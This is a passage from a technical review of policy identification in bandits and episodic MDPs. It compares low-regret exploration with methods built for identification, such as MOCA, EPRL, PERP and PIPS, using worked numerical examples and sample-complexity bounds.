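The difference between polynomial and exponential decay may appear only in extremely long runs. Take three arms with averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a learner that pulls inferior arms as rarely as Lai and Robbins's result allows. The steps above give a lower bound on its simple regret of about 0.05 × n^(−26.7). The upper bound for uniform sampling, 0.1 exp(−n/300) + 0.2 exp(−n/75), drops below this only after about 92,000 rounds, when both are around 10⁻¹³⁴. Since these are only bounds, uniform sampling may overtake the learner much earlier, but the theorem does not prove this. Bubeck and colleagues advise reading their result as asymptotic.

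They also found that UCB often does better than uniform sampling for moderate n, especially when there are many arms. One of their examples has a best arm, a second arm with gap Δ, and many others with gap 2Δ. With 20 arms, uniform sampling gives each arm 5% of the pulls. UCB pulls inferior arms roughly in proportion to 1/Δᵢ². If the best arm gets as many pulls as its closest rival, these two get about 15% each and the others about 4%. UCB therefore collects about three times as much data as uniform sampling on the two arms that are hardest to tell apart.

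Their simulations are consistent with this. Each used 20 arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and averaged the simple regret over 10,000 runs. In one experiment, uniform sampling did comparatively well for about the first 80 rounds. For moderate n, UCB had the advantage in both experiments. The plots did not reach the point at which uniform sampling overtakes UCB, because simple regret in long runs was often too small for the computer to represent accurately.

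These results favour concentrating on the better arms, which a learner can do without trying to keep its regret low. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe Successive Rejects, which in each phase samples all remaining arms equally and then drops the one with the lowest average reward. Its simple regret is of order exp(−c n/(H ln A)), where c is a constant and H = Σ 1/Δᵢ² over the inferior arms. This rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

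Sequential Halving is similar but drops half of the arms at a time. With 16 arms and 1,600 pulls, it has four stages of 400 pulls. Every arm gets 25 pulls in the first stage, the surviving eight get 50 each in the second, the next four get 100 each, and the last two get 200 each. Each finalist gets 375 pulls in total, compared with 100 under uniform sampling. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for every ε, once the budget is large enough, the probability that the method's recommendation falls short by more than ε decreases exponentially with the number of pulls. The method does not need ε as an input. Its worst-case simple regret is also of order √(A/n), up to logarithms. Uniform sampling is thus a weak representative of methods built for identification, and its losses to UCB do not show that regret is the right thing to minimise.

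### A state that good policies rarely visit

In an MDP, the quickest route to the state a learner wants to study may begin with a poor action, as in Wagenmaker and colleagues' first example. That example resembles the earlier two-step example but has different rewards.

Every episode starts in s₀. Action a₁ gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₁ with probability 1 − p and to s₂ with probability p. Action a₂ gives no reward and always leads to s₂. At the second step, in both s₁ and s₂, the better action gives a mean reward of 0.5 + Δ and the other gives 0.5. The example allows a different gap Δ in each state, but one value is enough here. The best policy takes a₁ first and then the better action in whichever state follows.

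To find the better action in s₂ with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² visits to that state. If it always starts with a₁, only a fraction p of its episodes get there, so it needs about log(1/δ)/(pΔ²) episodes. If it starts with a₂, every episode gets there, so log(1/δ)/Δ² episodes are enough. With p = 0.01, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 30,000 episodes against 300. A learner that uses a₂ to reach s₂ also needs about 300 episodes that start with a₁, to learn what to do in s₁.

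A low-regret learner should avoid a₂, the quick route to s₂. Each use of a₂ loses one unit of reward, so 300 direct visits to s₂ add 300 to the learner's regret. If it waits for a₁ to lead there by chance, it loses only 0.1 each time it tries the worse action in s₂, or about 15 over 300 visits. Neither loss counts against a learner that only has to name a policy at the end.

Optimism does not solve the problem. Once the learner knows the first step's rewards and transitions, it can work out that a₂ yields at most 1 in total, even if s₂ is as good as possible. Action a₁ yields 1 immediately and about 0.6 more afterwards. Since a₂ is worse whatever the learner might find in s₂, an optimistic learner stops taking it. But the learner still doesn't know what to do in s₂ when a₁ leads there.

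Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that the same applies to optimistic methods with stopping rules designed for identification, such as BPI-UCBVI. It also applies to non-optimistic methods that take only actions that might still be optimal. Any of these methods would rule out a₂ early and lose the quickest way to study s₂.

### How low the regret has to be

For their proof, Wagenmaker and colleagues call an algorithm low-regret if its expected regret over K episodes is at most

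C₁K^α + C₂

for every K, where C₁ and C₂ are constants and α is between 0 and 1. The learner runs such an algorithm for K episodes and may then use the data in any way to propose a policy, including one it has never played. The result therefore doesn't depend on a crude recommendation rule, such as drawing one of the past policies at random. A better rule could not make up for the missing data about s₂.

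In the first example, every use of a₂ adds about 1 to the regret, so the learner can take it at most about C₁K^α + C₂ times. The expected number of visits to s₂ is then at most

pK + C₁K^α + C₂.

This must be at least of order log(1/δ)/Δ². If the last two terms contribute little to it, K must be at least of order log(1/δ)/(pΔ²). Their formal version, in which the learner must find an optimal policy, makes this condition precise by requiring log(1/δ)/Δ² to be at least a constant times the larger of C₂ and C₁^(1/(1−α)) p^(−α/(1−α)).

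This condition excludes some learners that theorists would usually say have low regret. With two steps, three states, two actions and a constant of 1, the worst-case rate √(H³SAK) is √(48K). Regret of that size allows about 280 uses of a₂ in the first 1,700 episodes. Together with the roughly 17 visits through a₁, these are enough to learn s₂ when Δ = 0.1. The worst-case guarantee alone therefore does not force the learner to wait for 30,000 episodes. That wait applies to learners that stop taking a₂, as optimistic ones do.

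With a smaller gap, the regret guarantee itself slows identification. At Δ = 0.01, the learner needs about 30,000 visits to s₂. Making that many visits while keeping regret to at most √(48K) takes about 2 million episodes, whereas the direct route still takes one episode per visit.

### Ever rarer states

Wagenmaker and colleagues' second example replaces s₂ with a series of increasingly rare states. At the first step, the best action a⋆ earns 1 and leads to one of S states. It leads to sᵢ with probability close to 2⁻ⁱ, so to s₁ about half the time, to s₂ about a quarter of the time, and so on. For each sᵢ there is also an action that earns nothing and always leads there. At the second step, a⋆ earns 0.9 on average in every state and each of the other S actions earns 0.1.

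For a policy that starts with a⋆, a mistake in sᵢ loses 0.8 × 2⁻ⁱ, so the required accuracy ε determines how many of these states the learner has to get right. With S = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bandit lower bound in the paper's proof implies that finding the best action in one of these states takes at least about 25 visits. Visiting each of the 20 states directly 25 times would take 500 episodes. The table shows how long a learner that always starts with a⋆ would take to make 25 visits to the rarest state in which a single mistake would lose more than ε.

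| Required accuracy ε | Rarest such state | How often a⋆ leads there | Episodes for 25 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | s₂ | 1 in 4 | 100 |
| 0.001 | s₉ | 1 in 512 | 13,000 |
| 0.000001 | s₁₉ | 1 in 524,288 | 13 million |

Their Proposition 6 shows more generally that, for small enough ε, down to about 2⁻ˢ, a learner that relies on a low-regret algorithm needs at least on the order of S log(1/δ)/ε episodes. MOCA, which they designed for identification, finds the optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in S. At the smallest ε, 1/ε is about 2ˢ, so the difference is exponential.

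The proposition is too strong as a claim about every algorithm that meets the definition. A learner that explores first and then commits to the policy that looks best can have regret of order K^(2/3), which satisfies the definition with α = 2/3. But it can visit every sᵢ directly while exploring, and so find the optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in S.

The error is in one line of the proof. The proof starts from a correct inequality, that the visits a learner needs cannot exceed the detours its regret bound allows plus a term of order εK. Solving for K requires dividing both the visits and the detours by ε, but the proof divides only the visits. Once this is corrected, the result requires S log(1/δ) to be at least a constant times the larger of C₂ and C₁^(1/(1−α)) ε^(−α/(1−α)), a condition like the one in the first example. For a fixed regret bound and a fixed S, δ must therefore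 be very small. The example still shows that a learner which nearly always plays a⋆ can take exponentially longer than necessary, but not that every learner with slowly growing regret must do so.

Simulations give separate evidence about particular algorithms. Kone and Jamieson adapted this example and compared their own identification method with the optimistic BPI-UCBVI; PSRL, which draws a plausible MDP at random in each episode and plays the best policy for it; and a variant of PSRL. They switched off all the stopping rules and recorded how often each method's current recommendation was exactly optimal. Their method's lead was larger here than in the other two environments they tried, a combination lock and a chain of states with the main reward at the far end. In those two, the optimal policy passes through the states that the learner has to study, so playing good policies also collects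 the data it needs.

Later theory has mostly accepted that low-regret exploration cannot achieve the best instance-dependent rate for identification on every MDP. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* starts from this result and studies what rate optimistic methods do achieve. It also shows that inserting an instance-dependent regret bound into the regret-to-PAC conversion can be misleading, since on one MDP no correct identification method can achieve the sample complexity that the conversion suggests. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) extends the separation to linear MDPs, where d numerical features describe each state-action pair. On its examples, low-regret algorithms are worse than its identification method by at least a factor of d.

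### When the rare state matters

The argument's main weakness is that a state good policies rarely visit has little effect on their value. In the first example, a policy that starts with a₁ and then takes the wrong action in s₂ loses only pΔ = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per episode, compared with the 1.6 that the best policy earns. If ε is 0.01, the learner can recommend either action in s₂. It then only needs to learn what to do in s₁, which a₁ reaches in 99% of episodes, so about 300 episodes are enough for a low-regret learner too. The comparison between 30,000 and 300 applies only when ε is below 0.001.

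The required accuracy ε limits the advantage of direct exploration. Direct exploration learns s₂ faster by a factor of 1/p, but s₂ matters only if pΔ is greater than ε, so the factor must be less than Δ/ε when the state matters. Since Δ is at most 0.5 in this example, the factor is below 50 when ε = 0.01 and below 5 when ε = 0.1. Wagenmaker and colleagues are right that the factor can be arbitrarily large, but only if ε can be arbitrarily small.

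*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) makes a similar point about contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a randomly drawn context before choosing an arm. Finding the best arm in every context may take many more samples than finding a policy that does well on average. The paper argues that in practice people are often satisfied with a policy that does very well on average, even if it chooses badly in a few rare contexts.

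Rare states can matter together even if none matters alone, but this doesn't necessarily favour direct exploration. Suppose the best first action leads to one of 100 states, each with probability 0.01, and the learner needs 300 visits to each. Direct exploration takes 30,000 episodes, because each episode can visit only one of these states. A learner that always plays the best first action also visits each state about 300 times in 30,000 episodes, although it needs somewhat more episodes to be sure that none falls short. Direct exploration has a large advantage only when the best policy visits the important states very unevenly, so the second example uses probabilities that halve from one state to the next.

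Exploring directly can also waste effort. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that MOCA would learn a good action in any state that some policy can easily reach, even if no near-optimal policy ever goes there. If p were zero in the first example, s₂ would be such a state, and a low-regret learner would rightly ignore it.

The objection is weakest when the user needs a very small ε or the exact optimal policy. It is also weaker when the rare state has a large gap. If the wrong action in s₂ lost 0.5 instead of 0.1, the loss per episode would rise from 0.001 to 0.005, and the state would matter at larger values of ε.

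### Why this does not contradict the worst-case results

The same calculation shows how a low-regret learner can be optimal in the worst case and still be far too slow on a particular problem. If s₂ matters, then pΔ > ε, and so

1/(pΔ²) = p/(pΔ)² < p/ε².

The time a low-regret learner waits to reach s₂ is therefore always less than 1/ε², up to a factor of log(1/δ). For problems as small as the first example, the worst-case rate H³SA/ε² is 48 million at ε = 0.001, again with constants set to 1. The slow method needs about 10,000 episodes on that example and the fast one about 100. Both are well within the worst-case rate, so a worst-case guarantee cannot distinguish between them.

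Bandits behave in the same way. Bubeck and colleagues give a worst-case lower bound of (1/20)√(A/n) on simple regret for bandits with A arms. Uniform sampling and UCB both achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. The exponential advantage of uniform sampling appears only when the gaps stay fixed as n grows. In the worst case, the hardest gap shrinks as n grows. When Δ is about √(A/n), the exponent Δ²n/A is about 1, so the exponential term has barely started to fall.

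Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call minimising simple regret "fundamentally different" from minimising regret. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) states that there is no fundamental trade-off between the two, since algorithms that are optimal for regret can also achieve optimal simple regret up to constant factors. Both claims are correct because the first concerns a fixed bandit as n grows, while the second concerns worst-case rates.

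Worst-case rates can agree even when the learner is free to explore differently. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) studies logistic bandits, where each reward is yes or no, with a probability that depends on the action's features. The usual lower bound on regret relies on a low-regret learner playing close to the best action most of the time and so learning little about other directions. That argument doesn't apply to a learner judged only on its recommendation, which can spend many rounds on poor but informative actions. The paper uses a different construction to prove that such a learner's simple regret still cannot fall faster than 1/√n in the worst case. Converting a low-regret algorithm already achieves this leading rate.

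The agreement depends on the kind of problem, and bandits with infinitely many arms are an exception. Suppose a newly drawn arm is within ε of the best with probability of order ε^β, so that good arms are rarer when β is larger. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report an algorithm with regret of order n^(1/2) for β up to 1 and n^(β/(1+β)) for larger β. Dividing by n gives the simple regret that a conversion would achieve. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) shows that a learner that only has to recommend an arm can keep the faster rate n^(−1/2) until β reaches 2, because it can use every round to explore. At β = 2, the conversion gives simple regret of order n^(−1/3) and direct exploration gives n^(−1/2), up to logarithms. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001.

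The agreement also depends on what the learner has to identify. In causal bandits, the learner intervenes on variables that may influence one another and the reward. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* considers a learner that must identify which variables directly affect the reward. Any policy that identifies them as well as uniform sampling does has regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

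## Algorithms that explore in order to identify a policy

When reward during learning doesn't count, a learner can play whichever policy produces the most useful data. It must work out how much data it needs about each state and which policies collect that data in the fewest episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues accounted for both in one measure of difficulty, the gap-visitation complexity, and designed the algorithm MOCA to achieve it.

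### Gap-visitation complexity

Suppose the learner explores with the same policy in every episode, and this policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability w. Telling an action with gap Δ from the best one takes about 1/Δ² tries, and so about 1/(wΔ²) episodes. The learner may not need to know the gap that precisely. If no policy reaches s with probability above W, a mistake there lowers a policy's value by at most W times the gap, so an accuracy of ε/W is enough. That takes W²/ε² tries, or W²/(wε²) episodes. The smaller of the two figures applies, which gives

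C(ε) = Σₕ min over π, max over (s, a), of min{1/(wₕ(s, a) Δ̃ₕ(s, a)²), Wₕ(s)²/(wₕ(s, a) ε²)} + H² |OPT(ε)|/ε².

The maximum is the time needed for the slowest state-action pair, and the outer minimum is over exploration policies π, chosen to make that time as short as possible. The sum is over the steps of the episode, each treated as a separate task. Δ̃ is the ordinary gap, except when a state has a unique best action, whose own gap is zero. For that action, Δ̃ is the smallest gap among the other actions in the state, because the learner must sample the best action too in order to compare them. OPT(ε) is the set of combinations of state, action and step with W Δ̃ ≤ 3ε, which are too close to separate at accuracy ε. The last term accounts for the extra data that MOCA uses to ensure that these near-ties do not add up to a large loss.

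A contextual bandit with two states shows how the terms behave. Each episode has one step, and the state is s₁ with probability 0.9 and s₂ with probability 0.1, whatever the learner does. Each state has two actions, and the worse one's expected reward is lower by 0.1 in s₁ and by 0.2 in s₂. The best exploration policy divides its visits to each state equally between the two actions. Up to constants and a factor of log(1/δ), finding the best action then takes 1/(0.45 × 0.1²) ≈ 222 episodes in s₁ and 1/(0.05 × 0.2²) = 500 in s₂, so the rare state determines the total.

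| Required accuracy ε | First term | Second term | C(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| 0.025 | 320 | 3,200 | 3,520 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 20,000 | 20,500 |
| 0.005 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The drop in the last row comes from the second term, which disappears once ε is small enough to separate every pair of actions. The drop cannot reflect the real difficulty of the problem, since any policy that is good enough at ε = 0.005 is also good enough at ε = 0.01. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the second term is necessary in general. It is unnecessary in this example, because a user who wants an accuracy of 0.01 can ask for 0.005 instead.

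In an MDP, the exploration policy can also choose how to reach a state. In the earlier example, the good first action leads to a rare state with small probability p, while a poor first action leads straight to it. A policy that takes the poor action half the time visits both second-step states often, so p has no effect on the complexity.

C(ε) is at most a constant times the worst-case rate H³SA/ε². Wagenmaker and colleagues also proved a partial converse for exact identification. Given any transitions up to some step and any gaps at that step, they construct an MDP with those transitions and gaps on which every method needs at least as many episodes, up to constants, as the first term gives for that step.

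### How MOCA works

MOCA, short for Monte Carlo action elimination, treats each state at each step as a bandit. It makes several passes, halving its tolerance ε each time.

1. MOCA estimates the reachability of every state and ignores those below ε/(2H²S). There are at most HS combinations of state and step, and a mistake in one loses at most H, so ignoring them all loses at most ε/2.
2. It starts at the last step. In each remaining state, it tries the actions, averages their rewards, and eliminates those that are clearly worse than the best. It then fixes one of the surviving actions as its choice for that state.
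3. It moves back one step. After trying an action there, it follows the choices already fixed for later steps until the episode ends, and it records the total reward from that point on. It eliminates actions on the basis of these totals.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the first step. If only one action survives in every state it has kept, it stops and recommends the resulting policy. Otherwise it starts a new pass with half the tolerance.

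If MOCA reaches the user's ε without stopping, it makes a final pass with additional sampling to ensure that the policy is ε-optimal.

Playing out the rest of the episode means that MOCA does not need to estimate transition probabilities to value an action. The average of the recorded totals is an unbiased estimate of what the action earns when the fixed choices follow it. Those choices may be slightly wrong, so the action that looks best before them may not be the truly optimal one. Wagenmaker and colleagues control this with a bound on how errors combine. If the action chosen in state s at step h is within eₕ(s) of the best one, given the choices that follow, then

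V⋆ − V(π̂) ≤ Σₕ max over π of Σₛ wₕ(s) eₕ(s),

where wₕ(s) is the probability that π visits s at step h.

This bound explains why MOCA estimates more reachable states more accurately, in proportion to their reachability. Suppose the error from a state may contribute 0.01 to the total. If some policy reaches the state in every episode, the learner's error there must be at most 0.01, which takes about 10,000 tries of each action, at one episode per try. If the reachability is 0.1, an error of 0.1 is small enough, and about 100 tries of each action suffice. Each try then takes about ten episodes, so the learner needs about 1,000 episodes per action.

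Errors from different states can still add up. If MOCA controlled each state separately, it would have to divide the permitted error among all HS pairs of step and state, and the number of episodes would grow with S³. It avoids this by grouping states that a single policy can reach with similar probability and setting each group's accuracy according to the probability of reaching it. An episode can be in only one of these states at a given step, so the group's total error is at most the probability of reaching the group times the largest error in it.

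To reach a group, MOCA replaces the real reward with an artificial one, which is 1 for a visit to any pair that still needs data and 0 otherwise. MOCA then runs EULER, a low-regret algorithm from Zanette and Brunskill (2019), on this reward. Once a pair has had enough visits, its reward drops to 0 and EULER restarts. MOCA saves the policies that EULER played and replays them when it needs more data from the group.

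MOCA uses a low-regret learner, although Wagenmaker and colleagues developed it after proving that low-regret exploration can be far too slow. Their objection applies to regret measured in the real reward, which discourages visits to states that good policies rarely reach. MOCA instead uses an artificial reward under which every missed visit to a target state counts as regret, so a low-regret learner has to reach those states often.

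### What MOCA guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, MOCA returns an ε-optimal policy within

C(ε) × H² × log(1/δ) × (logarithmic factors) + C′/ε

episodes, where C′ is polynomial in S, A, H, log(1/ε) and log(1/δ). If every state has a unique best action and ε is small enough, it returns the optimal policy, and ε no longer affects the bound.

The term C′/ε comes from learning to navigate. It grows more slowly than 1/ε² as ε shrinks, so Wagenmaker and colleagues call it lower-order, but it can be very large. For a group with reachability 2⁻ʲ, EULER runs for on the order of 2ʲ S³A²H⁴ log³(1/δ) episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, S³A²H⁴ is 10 million. For a problem as small as the two-state bandit, the navigation term could easily exceed the 500 in the table.

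The cube on the logarithm matters when the user wants near-certainty. At δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3 and its cube is about 27. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, they are about 23 and 12,000. As δ shrinks with everything else fixed, the lower-order term eventually dominates the bound. Wagenmaker and colleagues show how to reduce the cube to log(1/δ) times log log(1/δ), which still grows slightly faster than log(1/δ).

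MOCA's bound is also worse than necessary on the hardest problems, where it is of order H⁵SA/ε². This is H² times the rate that BPI-UCBVI achieves, or 100 times for episodes of 10 steps. The analysis allows for the largest possible variance of the recorded totals. Wagenmaker and colleagues believe that using the estimated variance instead, as UCBVI's tighter bonus does, would reduce the excess.

MOCA's bound is smaller than that of the optimistic method BPI-UCRL on some MDPs and larger on others. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound for BPI-UCRL that depends on the lowest positive probability of visiting each pair, whereas MOCA's depends on the highest, but the gaps in BPI-UCRL's bound are larger.

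### Gaps measured from the start of the episode

Those larger gaps address a weakness of MOCA, which may sample a state many times even if every route to it is poor. Suppose the first action on the way to a state loses 0.5, and the two actions available there differ by only 0.01. Telling those two actions apart takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 tries, but about 1/0.5² = 4 visits are enough to establish that no policy that goes there can be optimal.

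Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*, base their analysis on this idea. They assume that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, but rewards are random. Their return gap for a state-action pair is V⋆ minus the value of the best policy that passes through the pair. In the example, it is at least 0.5 for both actions. They prove that, with normally distributed rewards, any identification method must visit each pair a number of times proportional to log(1/δ) divided by the square of the larger of the return gap and ε.

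Adding up these visits overestimates the number of episodes, because one episode visits a pair at every step. With deterministic transitions, the MDP is a network in which each episode follows one path, so the problem is to find the fewest paths that give every pair its required visits. This is the minimum-flow problem from graph theory. Suppose the first action leads either to state x, which has three actions that need 100 visits each, or to state y, which has one action that needs 50. The learner must go to x 300 times and to y 50 times, so it needs 350 episodes. The first-step action that leads to x gets 300 visits even if it needs only 100.

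The EPRL algorithm eliminates actions once the data show with enough confidence that they are suboptimal. In each episode it plays the path that passes through the most under-sampled pairs, so it never has to solve the flow problem. Its sample complexity is within a factor of order H² of the lower bound, up to logarithms, and it is also optimal in the worst case for deterministic transitions. EPRL assumes the transitions are known, but if they are only known to be deterministic, a learner can find them all in at most SAH episodes, since one visit reveals where an action leads.

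This is the closest match between upper and lower bounds for any of these elimination methods, and it depends heavily on the transitions being deterministic. With random transitions, a policy may pass through a state only occasionally. The learner then has to estimate how often that happens, and it can no longer be sure of following a chosen path.

### Comparing whole policies

Another approach is to eliminate whole policies instead of single actions. PEDEL, the method from *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*, keeps a list of candidate policies, collects data that allow it to estimate all their values, and removes those that are clearly worse than the best. Kone and Jamieson give its leading term for tabular MDPs as H⁴ times

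Σₕ min over ρ, max over π, of Σ wₕ(s, a; π)²/(wₕ(s, a; ρ) × max{ε, Δ(π)}²),

where ρ is the exploration policy, π is a candidate, the inner sum runs over states and actions, and Δ(π) is the candidate's shortfall from the best policy. The ratio measures how uncertain the estimate of π's value is when the data come from ρ. A pair that π often visits and ρ rarely does contributes a lot of uncertainty. Poor candidates have a large Δ(π) and need only rough estimates. Neither this measure nor MOCA's is smaller on every MDP.

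PEDEL's main drawback is the length of its list of candidate policies. An MDP has up to A^(SH) deterministic policies, which is about 10³⁰ for 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps. Unless the user supplies a short list, PEDEL cannot run even on this small problem.

*Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) reduced the data needed to identify a good policy by estimating the differences between policies. For example, two marketing strategies for a rental website might treat most listings the same way, so data about those listings cannot help to choose between the strategies. By contrast, PEDEL estimates the full value of each policy and then subtracts, so it uses data on the behaviour the policies share.

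Narang and colleagues showed that estimating the differences, which is enough in bandits, is not enough in MDPs. In their example, the first step usually leads to a state where two candidate policies act alike. With probability at most about 3ε, it leads to one of two other states. One policy acts well in the first and badly in the second, and the other policy does the reverse. To choose between the policies, the learner has to know which of these two states comes up more often, and it cannot learn this from second-step data.

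Their algorithm, PERP, handles this with a reference policy.

1. It picks one of the remaining candidates as the reference and plays it enough times to learn how often it reaches each state.
2. It collects data where the other candidates depart from the reference, and from these it estimates how much more or less each of them earns.
3. It eliminates the candidates that fall clearly behind, halves its tolerance, and chooses a new reference.

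At ε = 0.01, with two steps per episode, the measure based on differences alone is at most 15 in this example. This is too low, because any method needs at least 100 × log(1/(2.4δ)) episodes. The measure behind PEDEL is at least 20,000. Omitting constants and logarithms, PERP's bound is instead the sum of H⁴ times the difference measure, which is at most 240 here, and 600 for learning the reference policy. Narang and colleagues proved that neither part of their measure exceeds PEDEL's. If an organisation has used the reference policy for a long time, its records can replace PERP's first stage, learning the reference policy.

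In contextual bandits, the differences are enough even if the learner doesn't know how often each context occurs. The learner's actions don't affect the context, and learning the context frequencies never takes more data than learning the rewards.

PERP still has to go through every candidate policy. Its lower-order term is also close in size to the main term, since it grows as 1/ε^(5/3) while the main term can grow as 1/ε². At ε = 0.001, these factors are 100,000 and 1 million, and the smaller one is multiplied by a polynomial in S, A and H.

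### Exact identification as a game

Lower bounds on sample complexity describe what the learner has to rule out. For exact identification, meaning ε = 0, Kone and Jamieson express the bound as a game between the learner and an adversary. The learner chooses how often to visit each state-action pair, within what the transitions allow. The adversary then chooses an alternative MDP, M′, in which the true optimal policy is no longer optimal, and tries to make it as hard as possible to distinguish from the real one, M. The value of the game is the information that the learner gets per episode:

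Γ = max over w, min over M′, of Σ wₕ(s, a) KLₕ(s, a).

The sum is over all steps, states and actions, and KLₕ(s, a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions for that pair under M and M′. Any method that identifies the optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least log(1/(2.4δ))/Γ episodes on average.

The game is easy to solve in the two-state contextual bandit. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, changing an action's average by x provides x²/2 units of information per try. The adversary only has to reverse the order of the actions in one state, and the least detectable way is to move both averages just past their midpoint, so that each changes by half the gap Δ. A learner that tries the two actions equally often then gets Δ²/8 units per visit to the state. This is 0.9 × 0.1²/8 = 0.0011 units per episode if the adversary changes s₁, and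 0.1 × 0.2²/8 = 0.0005 if it changes s₂. The adversary therefore changes s₂, and the learner needs at least 2,000 × log(1/(2.4δ)) episodes, or about 4,200 at δ = 0.05. The factor of 2,000 is four times the gap-visitation complexity, which is 500 because it leaves out constants.

In a general MDP, the adversary can alter transitions as well as rewards, and the set of alternatives has an irregular shape. Finding the hardest alternative is then a non-convex optimisation problem with no known efficient general method.

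### The same constraints when reward counts

A learner that wants low regret also has to rule out alternative MDPs, but the relevant quantity is the reward it loses for each unit of information. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, restate the known lower bound in this form. It applies to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of K on every MDP in the class, and to MDPs with a unique optimal policy. In the long run, their regret divided by log K is at least

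min over π, max over M′, of (V⋆ − V(π))/(information that π gives against M′ per episode).

Here the adversary has fewer alternatives, because M′ must agree with the real MDP on every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits. A low-regret learner plays that policy most of the time, so it would detect any difference there without losing reward.

In the contextual bandit, M′ can therefore change only the worse action in a state, by raising its average above that of the best one. Each try of this action gives Δ²/2 units of information and adds Δ to the regret, so the regret per unit of information is 2/Δ, which is 20 in s₁ and 10 in s₂. A low-regret learner has to test the worse action in both states, so its regret grows at least as fast as 30 log K. The rare state s₂ dominated the identification bound but contributes only a third of this one. Waiting for s₂ takes many episodes but adds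 little regret, because the learner plays well in s₁ in the meantime.

No practical algorithm is known to match the lower bound on regret in episodic MDPs. Boone and colleagues propose π₀-PSRL, which separates the decision to explore from the choice of exploration policy. In each episode, it draws a random MDP that is plausible given the data so far. If the best policy for this MDP looks suboptimal under the learner's estimates, the learner plays a fixed exploration policy π₀. Otherwise it plays the policy that looks best. Its regret grows as log K, at a rate that depends on π₀. If π₀ picks actions uniformly at random, the rate in the contextual bandit is 55, compared with the best possible rate of 30. To match the lower bound, the learner would have to find the best exploration policy as it learns. The regret bound they prove also includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number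 of states, so it is informative only for very long runs.

### Sampling a challenger

Kone and Jamieson's algorithm, PIPS (policy identification via posterior sampling), approximates the identification game without solving it. It maintains a posterior, a probability distribution over MDPs given the data. Each episode goes as follows.

1. PIPS computes the policy that is best according to its current estimates.
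2. It draws MDPs at random from a widened version of the posterior until it finds one in which this policy is not optimal. That MDP is the challenger, a role it shares with the second candidate in top-two sampling for bandits.
3. It gives each state-action pair an artificial reward equal to the divergence between its estimates and the challenger. It then adjusts its exploration policy slightly to collect more of this reward.
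4. It plays the exploration policy. Occasionally it instead aims for a randomly chosen pair, so that no reachable pair goes without data.

The challenger acts as the adversary in the game. Draws differ most from the current estimates where data are scarce, so challengers usually differ from those estimates at pairs that the learner has rarely visited and that matter to the choice of policy. Like MOCA, PIPS uses low-regret methods to collect an artificial reward. The adjustment in step 3 uses a low-regret online learning algorithm, and the detours in step 4 use an update from UCBVI.

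PIPS stops when a large number of draws in a row fail to produce a challenger. Kone and Jamieson proved that its expected number of episodes is at most

log(1/δ)/Γ + o(log(1/δ)),

where the second term becomes negligible relative to the first as δ goes to zero. In that limit, PIPS matches the lower bound exactly, including the constant. The probability that the posterior assigns to MDPs with a different optimal policy also falls as e^(−Γt) after t episodes, which is the fastest rate any method can achieve. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards and a unique optimal policy.

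Kone and Jamieson report that PIPS needs on the order of S²AH operations per episode, the same as standard methods that estimate the transitions. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, S²AH is 2,000, compared with PEDEL's 10³⁰ policies. But this counts only one draw from the posterior, and PIPS may need many because challengers become rare as evidence for the best policy accumulates. In practice, Kone and Jamieson suggest stopping after about (SAH/δ) log(tSAH/δ) failed draws. In the same example, with δ = 0.05 at episode 10,000, that is about 70,000 draws, so the stopping test alone takes about 140 million operations. This is easy for a computer when the table is small, but the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, and the theory is strongest for small δ.

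PIPS had its largest lead over optimistic and posterior-sampling methods on the MDP with increasingly rare states. All three test environments were small. The chain, known as RiverSwim, had 8 states and episodes of 10 steps. The combination lock had 10 steps and 3 actions, and the right action failed 1% of the time. Kone and Jamieson report averaging the results over 50 runs in their text but 64 in their captions.

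Over 10,000 episodes on the MDP with rare states, the number of draws needed to find a challenger grew exponentially under PIPS but only polynomially under PSRL. This is consistent with the theory that PIPS rules out alternatives much faster. All the competitors in these experiments explore by playing policies that might be optimal, so the results support exploring for information but do not show whether PIPS needs less data than MOCA or PERP.

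### Approximate answers and moderate confidence

PIPS matches the lower bound only for exact identification. When ε is above zero, several policies may be good enough, and the learner should verify whichever is easiest to verify. In the contextual bandit at ε = 0.025, the wrong action in s₂ loses only 0.02, so the learner no longer needs to be sure about that state. The adversary now has to make the recommended policy more than 0.025 worse than the best, and the least detectable way to do so is to change s₁. Moving from exact identification to ε = 0.025 therefore reduces the lower bound from 2,000 log(1/δ) to about 540 log(1/δ), but it raises the complexity in MOCA's guarantee from 500 to 3,520.

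Kone and Jamieson sketch a version of PIPS for this case. It picks one policy that looks ε-optimal and keeps testing it while it still looks good enough, since switching between acceptable answers would waste data. They describe its guarantees as suboptimal. The stopping test is another obstacle because it may have to check every policy that looks ε-optimal, which brings back the problem that PIPS avoids at ε = 0.

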